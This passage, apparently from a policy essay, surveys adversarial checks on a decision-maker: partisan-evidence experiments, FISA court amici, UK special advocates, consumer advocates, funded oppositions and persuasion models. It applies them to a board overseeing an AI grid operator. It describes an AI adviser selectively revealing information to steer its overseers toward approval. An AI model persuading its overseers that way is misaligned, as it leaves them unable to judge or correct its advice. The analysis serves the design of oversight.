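When three-quarters of the facts went against them, the partisans bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the neutral students. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly. This is a weaker result than Dewatripont and Tirole's argument might lead one to expect, but it suggests that an advocate with a poor case will keep looking after a neutral investigator has stopped.

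The larger effect was on the balance of evidence that reached the judge. The first figure in each table entry is the share of that evidence favouring the partisan in mixed pairs, or the weaker side in other pairs.

| Who presented the facts | Evidence found 50–50 | Evidence found 25–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral students | About 50–50 | About 25–75 |
| Two partisans | About 50–50 | About 36–64 |
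| One partisan and one neutral student | 60–40 | About 33–67 |

Two partisans made a weak case look stronger than it was. Lind and colleagues see some value in this when the first facts found are unrepresentative, because the losing side's extra work helps to correct the false impression. But when the first facts give a true picture, the judge underrates the stronger case. A delegate that is usually right would often have its case underrated in this way, and the board would reject more of its good advice.

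The last row of the table suggests that a neutral auditor may not balance a persuasive delegate. The partisan sent the judge almost only favourable facts and the neutral student sent a fair sample, so the combined facts favoured the partisan. When the evidence already favoured the partisan by 75 to 25, the split in what the judge received was 88 to 12. When the evidence was balanced, only a second partisan removed the tilt. No judge decided these cases, so the experiment shows which facts would have reached a judge, but not how a sensible judge would have interpreted them.

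In later experiments by Thibaut, Walker and their colleagues, participants also tended to rate adversarial procedure as fairer than inquisitorial procedure, even when they lost. In the management experiments, by contrast, organised conflict left group members less satisfied. Litigants may value adversarial procedure because it gives them control over how the court hears their case, whereas colleagues in a meeting usually have that control anyway. Still, a procedure can feel fair without being accurate, and the partisan students in the tavern case saw their own behaviour as less fair than the neutral students saw theirs.

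Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, use a statistical model to compare the accuracy of adversarial and inquisitorial procedures. In their model, an adversarial judge works from the most favourable evidence each side can find, while an inquisitorial judge averages a sample. They find that neither method is always more accurate. For example, ten estimates of the cost of cleaning the farmer's well might be scattered around the true figure. If they are spread evenly between two limits, the midpoint between the highest and the lowest is usually a better guide than the average. If most cluster in the middle and a few lie far out, the average is better.

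The midpoint between the two sides' estimates is reliable only when both sides search equally hard. Suppose experts give honest estimates spread evenly from nothing to £300,000, and the true cost is £150,000. The farmer can afford two experts and presents the higher estimate, which will average £200,000. The factory consults fifty and presents the lowest, which will average about £6,000. A judge who splits the difference will award about £103,000 on average, nearly a third too little.

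### When one side has the better lawyer

Demougin and Deffains (2008) find in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* that wealth is the main limit on how much each side can investigate in an adversarial system, which can lead to large inequalities. They calculate that any given level of justice costs society less under the adversarial procedure. An inquisitorial system may still be better because the state controls all spending on investigation.

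How much lawyers matter is hard to measure because people with strong cases or plenty of money may hire better ones. Philadelphia's murder cases allow an unusually fair comparison. Since April 1993, the city has assigned every fifth case to its public defenders, the Defender Association, and the rest to court-appointed private lawyers, according to the Innocence Project's *New Report on Indigent Defense Examines Philadelphia Homicide Verdicts* (2013). The defendants were too poor to hire their own lawyers, and the order in which cases arrived was unrelated to their strength.

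Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, used this rule to compare public defenders with appointed lawyers. The public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, the probability of a life sentence by 62%, and expected time in prison by 24%. Anderson and Heaton also interviewed judges and lawyers, and concluded that the appointed lawyers had fewer resources and worse incentives than the defenders, and were more isolated.

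These are large effects for a contest between qualified lawyers in the same courts. If the appointed lawyers' clients were convicted in 50 cases out of 100, the defenders' clients would be convicted in about 40. Both groups should contain roughly the same share of guilty people, so at least ten of those 200 verdicts must have been wrong. The study cannot show which ones. The defenders may have saved innocent people from prison, or won acquittals and lesser verdicts for murderers. In either case, verdicts depended partly on the lawyer rather than on what the defendant had done. A grid system could outclass a human rival by far more than one Philadelphia lawyer outclassed another.

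### Rules that narrow the gap

Courts have several ways to limit the stronger side's advantage. Disclosure rules make each party hand over relevant documents before the trial, and American prosecutors must also reveal important evidence that helps the defendant. Disclosure corresponds to the clue that Mr. Right gets in Block and Parker's experiment. But a party can also use disclosure to burden its opponent. Zywicki notes that a plaintiff can question a company's senior officials for hours without paying for their time. A delegate could similarly burden its rival by handing over millions of lines of fault logs, so the rival would need the means to search them.

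Some judges give each side the same number of hours to present its case. This keeps a rich party from taking more time, but it doesn't equalize preparation or skill, and a better advocate may gain more from each hour.

Since 1963 the US Supreme Court has read the Constitution as requiring states to provide lawyers for poor people facing serious criminal charges. Yet both groups of defendants in Philadelphia had publicly funded lawyers, and the gap between them was still large. Besides a fee, a rival to the grid system would need staff, colleagues to consult and an income that did not depend on pleasing the people who appointed it.

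Judges can also exclude evidence that is likely to mislead, such as second-hand reports of what someone said or stories about a defendant's bad character. Tullock objected that this keeps relevant facts from the court, and that judges apply the same rules even when there is no jury to confuse. Zywicki replies that the rules discourage lawyers from spending money on finding damaging information that would do little to help the court find the truth. Such rules work best against tricks that courts have seen before. The grid board could not list every misleading argument in advance, but it could refuse to consider any forecast that the rival had been unable to reproduce.

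All these rules presuppose that both parties take part, and some courts, including those that approve secret surveillance, have traditionally heard only the government.

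## Appointing an opponent where only one side is heard

In 1978, when Congress was planning a secret court to approve foreign intelligence surveillance, Representative George Danielson asked at a hearing who would argue against the government in that court. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (Patel and Koreh, 2022) quotes his own answer: "I respectfully submit we have none." Congress created the court anyway, and for most of the next four decades its judges heard only the government.

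Lawmakers have since added an opponent there and in two other settings where the decider used to hear mainly one expert party. In Britain, a government law officer can appoint a "special advocate" when the government relies on evidence that the other party may not see. Many American states pay consumer advocates to oppose electricity companies before the commissions that set prices.

| | US surveillance court | UK special advocates | US consumer advocates |
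|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the opponent? | The court | A government law officer | Usually the governor or the state's attorney general |
| What may the opponent see? | Whatever the court considers relevant, within security limits | The secret evidence | The company's records, on request |
| What does the opponent gain? | A fee, if the court grants one | A fee from the government | A salary, and a budget for experts |
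| Must the decider hear the opponent? | Only after appointing one | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides? | The judge | The judge | The commissioners |
| Can the opponent appeal? | No | The person represented can | Usually |

### The surveillance court's outside advocates

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of eleven federal judges. At first they ruled on requests to watch particular people. After 2001 they also approved whole programmes, including one in which the National Security Agency (NSA) built a huge database of Americans' phone records. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed that programme in 2013. In 2015 Congress considered giving the court a permanent special advocate, but instead passed a weaker measure under which the court would keep a list of outside experts and call on them as *amici curiae* ("friends of the court").

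*Title 50* of the U.S. Code sets out their role. The court must appoint an amicus when it thinks an application involves "a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. In other cases it may appoint one. The amicus can address only the issues the court has identified, and the government may withhold privileged information. If the court refuses an application, the government can ask a higher court to review the decision. If the court approves one, the amicus can do nothing more, and the higher court takes up the case only if the first court sends it a question of law.

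Appointments are rare. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven in 2024, involving five people, while the court received 352 applications that year. Two people working on the same case count as two appointments, so there may have been fewer than seven cases.

Most applications concern a single target and raise no new question of law, which may justify the low number. But a legally routine application can still contain factual errors. In 2016 and 2017 four judges in turn approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, without hearing an opponent. The Justice Department's inspector general later found "so many basic and fundamental errors" in the four applications, including omissions of evidence in Page's favour. Chin, in *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, thinks these errors would probably have stayed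 hidden without the public uproar over the investigation. The rule for appointing amici covers applications that raise new legal questions, so it did not apply to these.

Judges sometimes resist the government without an opponent's help. In 2025 they received 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). They granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three outright. These figures don't include problems the judges might have noticed if an opponent had been looking for them.

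Patel and Koreh call the amici's first five years "mixed at best". The court appointed nobody in several cases that seemed to raise new or important legal questions. When it did appoint amici, it mostly rejected their legal arguments, and it imposed changes only where there was overwhelming evidence that agencies had broken the rules. Chin interviewed six amici, two former judges, and three former government lawyers, and also found that the amici had a limited effect on privacy. People had commonly worried that adding an opponent would interfere with the collection of timely intelligence, but he found no substantial interference.

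More recent cases look better for the amici. In January 2025, after appointing one, the court refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique because the government had not shown probable cause, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025). The next month, two amici took part in a case about a plan to collect foreigners' communications about drug trafficking. The court held that the NSA's and CIA's rules for handling information about Americans were too loose, and approved the plan in April after the government tightened them, according to a second ODNI release. Neither case shows that an amicus changed a judge's mind, because judges appoint amici mainly in cases they already find difficult and might have ruled against the government anyway.

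### What Congress changed in 2024

The drug-trafficking plan came under Section 702 of the surveillance law, which let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each target. The court reviewed the rules for this collection about once a year. In April 2024 Congress required the court to appoint an amicus for these reviews too, unless it found that an appointment was inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. The court normally has 60 days to complete a review. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes a review that began in January 2025. Amici had three weeks from their appointment to file a brief, the government replied nine days later, and the judge approved the rules on 18 March.

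For these reviews, the court must also prefer, as far as practicable, people who know about both civil liberties and intelligence collection. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, objects that this favours former government officials. Their knowledge of the programmes helps them ask good questions, but they may share the agencies' assumptions.

Another part of the current law comes closer to addressing the problem in the Page case. When the government wants to watch an American, even in a routine case, the court must have a lawyer review the application and write an analysis of its evidence and weaknesses. But the law gives the lawyer only the application, with no power to search the FBI's files. A lawyer who saw only the Page applications could have spotted weak reasoning in them but might have missed the evidence that was left out.

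Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection has continued under court approvals that have not yet expired, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Congress had not restored the section by 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The rules on amici are in a different part of the law and remain in force, but unless Congress acts, amici will have no new Section 702 reviews to join. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* now lists ten people, two of whom joined in February.

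Outsiders cannot yet judge how well the newest arrangement worked because the government has not published the court's March 2026 opinion, the last before the lapse. EPIC, a privacy group, is suing to obtain it.

### Special advocates who cannot speak to their client

In a British closed material procedure, the government's opponent takes part in the case but cannot see some of the evidence. Suppose a man sues the government for helping a foreign state to torture him. The government says he attended a terrorist training camp in March 2009, and its evidence comes from an informer. The judge can read the informer's report, but the man and his own lawyers cannot. A special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, reads it and argues for him in the secret part of the hearing.

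Once a special advocate has read the secret evidence, she can no longer discuss the case freely with the man whose interests she represents. Suppose the evidence concerns something he allegedly did in March. He may have been in hospital that month and could prove it if anybody told him that the date mattered. He can still write to her, but she needs the court's permission to put a question to him, and the government sees the question and may object. In Block and Parker's experiment on hidden facts, the adversarial procedure did better when the deserving party had a clue to those facts. Here the advocate has the evidence, but the rules limit what she can ask the man who may know what is wrong with it.

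Courts have eased this problem in some cases. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements, must be told enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions. The rule does not cover every kind of claim, and it might not help the man suing over torture.

Special advocates are among the procedure's sharpest critics. Thirty-three of them made a joint submission to an official review in 2021. Between them, they had worked on every case under the Justice and Security Act 2013, which extended the procedure to ordinary civil claims (UK Human Rights Blog, *Secret Justice*, 2021). Special advocates have long complained about the ban on communication, and also that the government hands over evidence late, that they have too little support, and that they have no practical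 way to call their own witnesses. For instance, an advocate who thinks a translation of an intercepted call is wrong needs a security-cleared linguist to say so.

Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, conducted the review, which covered the procedure's first five years, up to June 2018, but did not begin until February 2021 (UK government's *Review of closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013*). He recommended improving the procedure, including by giving special advocates better support, rather than abolishing it. In its response, the UK government called his report "thorough and informative".

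Angus McCullough, a special advocate since 2002, was not satisfied. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) wrote that he would return to the role only if the government carried out Ouseley's recommendations, and asked for "concrete measures rather than open-ended declarations of intent". The government needs special advocates to make secret hearings defensible, so their refusal to serve puts some pressure on it. But a refusal also leaves fewer experienced people to represent those whose cases are already under way.

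### Consumer advocates against electricity companies

When an American electricity company wants to raise its prices, it usually has to ask a state commission. The company presents its costs and proposes a rate of return for its shareholders. Large factories can afford to send lawyers to oppose the increase. An increase that costs each of a million households $20 a year takes $20 million a year from them, but no single household would pay for a lawyer to save $20.

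From the 1970s, as energy prices rose, many states set up offices to represent these households. A consumer advocate can typically demand the company's records, hire accountants and engineers, cross-examine the company's witnesses and challenge the result in court. These powers are much closer to those of a party in an ordinary trial than the powers of an amicus or a special advocate are.

Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014), in *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector*, tested whether these offices make a difference. They used several decades of state commissions' decisions on electricity prices to compare states that had an advocate with states that did not, controlling for other differences. Commissions allowed companies a lower return on shareholders' money where there was an advocate. For a company with $4 billion of shareholders' money, each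 half percentage point of return is worth $20 million a year.

It's less clear that the advocates caused the difference. States chose whether to create these offices, and a legislature that was angry about electricity bills might have both created an advocate and approved tougher commissioners. Comparing the same state before and after it created an office removes the effect of constant differences between states, such as size, but not of a change in public mood that led to both the office and the tougher commissioners. Companies that expect a hard fight may also ask for less, or wait until they have a stronger case, so the commission ends up ruling on a different set of requests.

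A lower return is also not necessarily a better decision. The advocate corrected an error if the company had been asking for too much, but may have left it unable to raise money for new power lines if the return was already about right. In the terms of the grid board example, the finding cannot separate c, the bad proposals advocates stop, from f, the good ones they spoil. It is therefore reasonable evidence that a funded opponent can influence a regulator, but weak evidence that the regulator becomes more accurate.

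### A critic for the regulator

Consumer advocates argue against the company, but the commission may need a critic too. Regulators can come to serve the industry they regulate, a problem known as regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery, because regulators get most of their information from the industry, may hope to work in it later, and can gradually adopt its view of what is normal.

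In *Regulatory Contrarians*, Brett McDonnell and Daniel Schwarcz (2011) propose attaching an independent critic to the regulator. This contrarian has access to the agency and some protection from it, and can investigate and publish criticism, but cannot make rules or decide cases. Ombudsmen and official consumer representatives are examples. They wrote the paper after the 2008 financial crisis, before which regulators had accepted many of the banks' assumptions about risk.

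The grid board could use a contrarian like this. While a rival advocate would attack the system's application, she would examine the board's own habits. She might point out, for example, that it had used the system's demand forecasts for six years without asking for any others. But the board could ignore her, as Israeli leaders could ignore their devil's advocate office. Publishing her reports makes that harder, but only if people with some power over the board read them. Chin's proposal for the surveillance court is partly similar, since his permanent special advocate would also audit applications that judges had already approved.

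### Access, money or a right to appeal

What matters most is the opponent's access, both to the cases and to the people who understand them. No amicus could object to the surveillance of Carter Page, because nobody had appointed one. The British case shows that access to documents is not enough if the opponent cannot talk to the people who understand them. For the grid board, this means letting the rival read the system's logs, question the engineers who maintain the lines, and object to any proposal, not just those the board already considers important.

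An opponent also needs money to turn the records into an argument. Consumer advocates have permanent staff and can hire experts, and theirs is the only one of the three arrangements where researchers have measured a shift in decisions. That is partly because price cases are public and numerous, while few outsiders can study secret courts. Still, a special advocate who has the evidence but cannot call an expert may be unable to show what is wrong with it.

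A right to appeal is most useful when the first decision-maker keeps repeating a mistake of principle. The surveillance court's judges had approved the bulk collection of phone records for years. The American Civil Liberties Union challenged the programme in the ordinary federal courts, where lawyers argued both sides, and in May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not permit it. An amicus with a right to appeal might have won a similar ruling sooner.

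But an appeal would help the grid board less than access or money would. Most of the board's likely mistakes are about facts of the grid, and an appeal panel that got those facts from the same AI system would probably make the same mistakes.

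## Publicly funded political oppositions

Several countries give public money to the parliamentary opposition. In this case the government is the delegate, the voters are the overseer, and the opposition is the rival advocate. Unlike a consumer advocate who challenges an electricity company in a price case, the opposition also seeks to replace the government it criticises.

### The British system

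Britain's Official Opposition is normally the largest party in the House of Commons outside the government. It must also be ready to take office if the government resigns, according to the parliamentary handbook quoted in the Hansard Society's *Back to Business* (2024). The government has no say in which party becomes the Opposition. If it is unclear which party is largest, the Speaker, who chairs the House, decides.

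The opposition's leader has had a statutory salary since 1937, on top of an MP's pay. Its senior whips, who organise its MPs' votes, also receive one, according to the House of Commons Information Office's *Ministerial Salaries* (2011). One MP complained in the 1937 debate that the leader would get £40 a week while the government refused pensions to the poor. He also argued, according to Hansard, the official record, that anyone who takes public money is "amenable to the House of Commons", where MPs can propose cutting a minister's salary. If MPs could also cut the opposition leader's salary, the government's majority would control its main critic's pay.

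The law reduces this risk by paying the Leader of the Opposition from the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account, under an authority that MPs do not have to renew each year. The prime minister's long freeze on ministers' pay also does not bind the leader, who decides personally whether to take the full salary, according to the Cabinet Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Ministerial and Other Salaries Act 1975 (Amendment) Order* (2026).

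Much more funding comes from Short Money, named after Edward Short, the minister who introduced it in 1975. An opposition party qualifies if it won at least two seats at the last general election, or one seat and 150,000 votes. The table applies the 2025/26 rates in the Members Estimate Committee's *Consolidated list of provisions of the Resolutions of the House* (2026) to the Conservatives, who won 121 seats and about 6.8 million votes in 2024.

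| Part of the grant | Rate for the year | Conservative entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | £22,853.25 for each seat | £2.77 million |
| Votes | £45.64 for every 200 votes | £1.56 million |
| Leader of the Opposition's office | Fixed sum | £1.06 million |
| Total | | £5.39 million |

Opposition parties also share about £251,000 for travel. Small parties get much less funding per vote. Reform UK won about 4.1 million votes in 2024 but five seats. The formula would give it about £1.05 million, but a party with five seats or fewer can receive no more than one and a half times an MP's staffing budget, or about £395,000. Reform therefore gets about 7% as much as the Conservatives for 60% as many votes.

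Parties may use the money to do research, develop and explain alternative policies, and shadow ministers, but not to campaign or raise funds. An independent auditor has to certify each year that they have followed these rules, and the payments stop if a party fails to publish its accounts on time.

The opposition also has a guaranteed hearing. In each session of Parliament, opposition parties choose the subject of debate on 20 days, and the Official Opposition gets 17 of them. Its leader can ask the prime minister up to six questions at each question time. If the leader proposes a vote of no confidence, by convention the government promptly makes time for it. One of the Official Opposition's MPs chairs the Public Accounts Committee, which examines how departments spend public money.

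These guarantees are limited. The government chooses the dates of opposition days, and the 20 days must cover the whole session, which can last well over a year. The session that began in July 2024 was still going in March 2026. Ministers must attend and reply, but their majority can vote down the opposition's motion.

The leader of the opposition appoints a shadow cabinet, whose members each follow one minister's work and speak for the opposition on it. Before a general election, the prime minister can authorise confidential talks between shadow ministers and senior civil servants, a practice that dates from 1964. The officials ask about the opposition's plans so that they can prepare to carry them out, but they do not advise on whether the plans are good. These talks make a change of government smoother, but do little to help the opposition check what the current government tells the public.

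### Canada, India and Germany

Canada began paying its opposition leader in 1905, more than thirty years before Britain. *Leader of the Official Opposition (Canada)* gives the allowance as $7,000 and cites a judgment that it was probably the world's first such state salary. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Leader of the Opposition* says it equalled a cabinet minister's pay. Prime Minister Wilfrid Laurier proposed the salary, arguing that the opposition leader was as much a part of the constitutional system as the prime minister. The Evening Post's *Canadian Affairs* (1905) put the new salary at £1,400 and Laurier's at £2,400.

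India passed a similar law in 1977, months after voters threw out a government that had jailed many of its opponents. One member called the bill a milestone when the Lok Sabha, the lower house, debated the *Salary and Allowances of Leaders of Opposition in Parliament Bill* (1977). The law, reproduced in the Ministry of Parliamentary Affairs' *The Salary and Allowances of Leaders of Opposition in Parliament Act, 1977* (2002), provides a salary, a rent-free house and secretarial help for the leader of the largest opposition party "recognised as such" by the Speaker. The majority in the Lok Sabha elects the Speaker.

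The law sets no minimum party size for the post of Leader of the Opposition in the Lok Sabha, but Speakers have refused recognition to parties with less than 10% of the seats. The post therefore stood empty from 1970 to 1977, from 1980 to 1989 and from 2014 to 2024, according to *Leader of the Opposition in Lok Sabha*. Congress, the largest opposition party after the 2014 and 2019 elections, won 44 and 52 seats, both short of the 55 it needed. A former secretary-general of the Lok Sabha argued in The Indian Express (2024) that there is no 10% rule for the post, because the Speaker's direction behind it concerns only facilities for parties. Congress had denied other parties the post in the 1980s, when it held more than 400 seats.

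Without an official leader of the opposition, India's opposition loses a salary and a seat on the committees that choose the head of the country's main crime investigation agency and the members of its human rights commission (BBC's *Rahul Gandhi's big test as India's opposition leader*, 2024). The post also gives its holder access to key meetings and documents, according to Semafor. When the vacancy came before the Delhi High Court, the government's lawyer replied that the leader of the largest party could sit on the selection committees instead, and that appointments would be valid even with a seat empty (Law and Other Things' *Delhi High Court on the Appointment of a Leader of Opposition*). The post stayed vacant until Rahul Gandhi of Congress took it in June 2024. The year before, Parliament had suspended 143 opposition members for protesting about a security breach, and then, with almost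 no debate, passed bills replacing the country's criminal laws.

Germany funds every parliamentary group, including those in government, and pays opposition groups a supplement. For 2026, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht der Präsidentin des Deutschen Bundestages nach § 58 des Abgeordnetengesetzes* (2025) sets the payment at €680,902 a month for each group plus €12,297 for each member. Opposition groups get an extra 15% of the first sum and 10% of the second. An opposition group of 100 members would receive €1.9 million a month plus a supplement of about €225,000. Berlin's state parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, pays a proportionally larger supplement, which in 2025 was nearly half the basic sum for each group.

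Extra funding doesn't give an opposition the powers that require a minimum share of seats. After the 2013 election, Germany's two largest parliamentary groups governed together, leaving the Left and the Greens with 127 of 630 seats. A quarter of the members can demand a committee of inquiry or ask the Federal Constitutional Court to review a law, so the opposition was 31 members short. The coalition changed parliament's rules of procedure to let 120 members use some of these rights until the next election, but it left out the power to bring laws before the court. The Left went to court to demand firmer rights.

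The opposition lost its case for special rights. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 May 2016* (2016), the judges accepted that the constitution protects effective opposition, including a realistic chance of becoming the majority. They wrote that an opposition must not depend on the majority's "benevolence" when overseeing the government. But the constitution gives the disputed powers to any quarter of the members of parliament, whichever side they are on, and the judges held that special rights for opposition groups would breach the equality of members. The opposition was left with the coalition's concession, which the judges noted the majority could amend at any time.

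The judges also argued, on practical grounds, that members on the government's side can question ministers too, and that special rights for the opposition would signal to them that their own oversight matters less. Members of the grid board could similarly stop checking the system's claims because they were paying somebody else to do it. *Does constitutional law have a theory of the opposition* objects that the judgment turns opposition into an attitude of individual members and so deprives it of practical effect. That seems right for a power that needs 31 government supporters to join an attack on their own ministers, which even the judges accepted they seldom do.

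### How an opposition differs from a devil's advocate

Unlike the Church's Promoter of the Faith, who gained nothing personally when a cause for sainthood failed, an opposition leader may become prime minister when the government falls. She also believes, at least broadly, that her party would govern better. Her party's job continues from one proposal to the next. She speaks mainly to voters, since government ministers are unlikely to change their minds.

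George Ball's colleagues weakened his dissent on Vietnam by giving it a regular slot in their meetings. An opposition also gets regular turns to speak, but it is hard to neutralize this way because its members advance by defeating the government rather than by getting along with it.

The same ambition gives them strong reasons to find faults and weak reasons to admit that the government is right. We should expect a well-funded opposition to raise both c, the share of bad proposals that a rival stops, and f, the share of good ones that it spoils. Suppose three in ten of a government's policies are bad, and the opposition attacks 95% of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones and supports the rest. A policy it attacks then has a 31% chance of being bad, barely above the original 30%, while a policy it supports has about an 18% chance. Voters therefore learn more from its rare support than from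 its attacks, unless they examine its reasons.

Sincerity is therefore only part of what makes an objector informative. An opposition may sincerely want to replace the government and still attack a policy that it would keep if it took office.

An opposition's desire to govern also has benefits. A party that expects to govern may soon have to keep its promises with the same budget and civil servants as the current government, so it has more reason than a party with no prospect of power to avoid criticisms that would embarrass it later. It also has to offer its own plan, which voters can compare with the government's.

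The audience affects which faults an opposition looks for. Most voters don't follow technical questions, and they judge a government's whole record at once every few years. A shadow minister with a week to spare may gain more by exposing a minister's expensive flight than by finding a mistake in the forecast of pension costs, even if the mistake costs a thousand times more. The grid board has only one subject and more time to study it, but it would still find a late report easier to judge than a flawed model of what happens when two power stations fail together. A rival trying to win would therefore have reason to look for late reports rather than flawed models.

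### Does the money improve scrutiny?

There is little direct evidence on whether publicly funding opposition parties improves scrutiny of the government. Supporters usually argue, as the Conservative MP Sir George Young did in 1999, that a well-briefed and well-resourced opposition is good for government too. White's *Short money* quotes him and warns that cuts could make it harder for parties to hold the government to account and develop policy, but adds that how parties use the money also matters. Young's argument is sensible, because a shadow minister without a researcher has to rely on whatever ministers publish and lobbyists supply. But it doesn't show how many government mistakes the money has helped to find.

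This would be difficult to measure. Funding rises with seats and votes, so the best-funded parties also have the most MPs to ask questions. A fairer test could compare British parties just above and below the five-seat line, which may get very different sums for similar numbers of MPs, but there are too few such parties to show much. Counting committees of inquiry would miss part of the effect because, as the German judges pointed out, the mere possibility of an inquiry can make a government more willing to disclose information. The inquiry may then be unnecessary.

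*Donations cap time?* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that British parties received a record £87 million in the third quarter of 2026, of which private donors gave £81.6 million. Two cryptocurrency billionaires gave Reform UK £36 million each, together more than thirteen times the Conservatives' Short Money for a year. Unlike Short Money, donations can pay for campaigning. But a rival that depends on two donors isn't obviously more independent than one that depends on the government.

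### What the government still controls

Ministers see advice and data that the opposition never gets, and have far more people to interpret them. If a researcher costs £60,000 a year with overheads, the Conservatives' Short Money would pay for about 90 people to follow a civil service of more than 500,000. The German judges accepted that oppositions have a harder time obtaining information, partly because governing groups are close to the ministries, and counted a rise in the opposition supplement from 10% to 15% as compensation. Funding helps an opposition analyse the documents it has, but does not give it access to those a ministry refuses to release.

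The government can also try to cut the money. In November 2015 the British finance minister proposed cutting Short Money by 19% and then freezing it for the rest of the Parliament. All opposition parties together could claim less than £10 million that year, so the cut would have saved under £2 million. The government presented the cut as part of reducing the cost of politics, and 19% was the average cut for departments without special protection. White replied that, if parties had to share in austerity, ministers might reasonably cut the budget for their own political advisers by as much.

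Ministers later backed away from the 19% cut, and the rates now rise each April with consumer prices. This protects the opposition's funding from inflation, but the link to prices is set by a resolution of the Commons, which a majority can change.

A stronger protection may be that governments expect to lose eventually. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 1st June 2026* (2026) records a minister's remark in the House of Lords that all parties must think about Short Money when they are in government. A governing party that cuts the opposition's funding may have to operate on the same budget in five years. The grid system would not have this reason for restraint, because it would not become the rival if it lost its post.

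### What a permanent rival would need

The grid board might keep a standing rival, a second operator with its own engineers and an AI system from another developer. The rival's funding should come from a charge on electricity bills that rises with prices and is guaranteed for longer than any board member's term. Otherwise a board tired of criticism could cut the funding after one bad year. The rules should also state exactly who qualifies as the rival, so that nobody can leave the post empty by refusing to recognise a candidate, as happened in India.

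The rival would need better access to data than a British opposition gets. It should receive the fault logs, demand readings and test results when the grid system does, without having to ask. Its hearings should be held on dates that neither the system nor the board can move, early enough for both sides to reply before the vote. The rival should choose the subject of some hearings, because the most serious problem may be one that nobody has put on the agenda.

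A credible chance of taking over is the hardest condition to meet. A shadow chancellor can become chancellor overnight because the Treasury's officials stay in their jobs and work for the new minister. The grid has no equivalent staff, because the system does the work itself. To be ready, the rival would need the control room that the system proposes to close, and would have to make its own forecasts every day and perhaps run one region for a month each year. This would also give the board two sets of results to compare.

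## Formal models of competition between persuaders

The effect of an opposition is hard to measure because nobody can rerun the same parliament without one. Economists can make that comparison with formal models. They specify what each adviser wants, what evidence each can produce and how the decision-maker reasons, then work out how much of the truth one adviser or several would reveal.

Many of these models use Bayesian persuasion, a framework that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced. The persuader, or sender, cannot lie and can influence the decider only by choosing in advance what investigation to run. The decider sees the investigation's design and result, then revises her beliefs with Bayes's rule.

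### A prosecutor with no opponent

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, use the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Each defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Without evidence, she would acquit everyone. The prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty, and he can design any investigation at no cost.

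With a perfectly accurate investigation, the judge would convict only the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate investigation that gives an incriminating result for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with that result is guilty with probability 0.5, which is just high enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts all 60, half of them wrongly. The prosecutor can't do better, because if one more innocent defendant got the incriminating result, the probability of guilt would fall below 0.5 and the judge would acquit the whole group.

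The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, so she isn't deceived, but she gains nothing from it. If she acquitted everyone, she would make 30 mistakes in 100 cases by letting guilty people go free. She makes the same number with the prosecutor's evidence, because she sends 30 innocent people to prison.

A single AI adviser can be almost as unhelpful. In Yachbes and Tardos (2026), *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, a user answers a series of yes-or-no questions, and an AI with access to all the answers has the objective of getting her to say yes as often as possible. Revealing information in the way that best serves this objective removes at most half the mistakes she would expect to make on her own, and none if the answers are statistically unrelated. A grid board that would get six questions in ten right by itself could expect to get at most eight right with such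 an adviser, and perhaps still only six.

### Adding a defender

Suppose there is also a defence lawyer who wants acquittals as much as the prosecutor wants convictions, and who can also commission any investigation. He can prove that one of the 60 defendants about to be convicted is guilty. That leaves 59, of whom 29 are guilty. The probability of guilt is now just under 0.5, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor can respond by clearing one innocent defendant, which leaves 58 with 29 guilty, and the judge convicts them all. One of the lawyers can always respond in this way until every defendant's guilt or innocence is known.

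In the model the lawyers choose their investigations at the same time, but the same reasoning applies. The prosecutor gains by revealing more if the judge's belief in a defendant's guilt is above 0 and below 0.5, and the defender gains by revealing more if it is at least 0.5 but below 1. The judge therefore ends up knowing whether each defendant is guilty, which economists call full revelation. The share of defendants convicted falls from 60% to 30%, and there are no mistakes. The prosecutor would have preferred the 60%, and the defender, acting alone, would have revealed nothing and had everyone acquitted.

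Gentzkow and Kamenica's general result depends on each sender being able to add to the information that others reveal but not take any of it away. Under this condition, stopping the senders from coordinating, adding more senders, or making their aims more opposed cannot make the set of possible outcomes less informative. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), the senders see their results privately and can hold some back. More competition still tends to increase information, as long as the decider can verify whatever the senders report.

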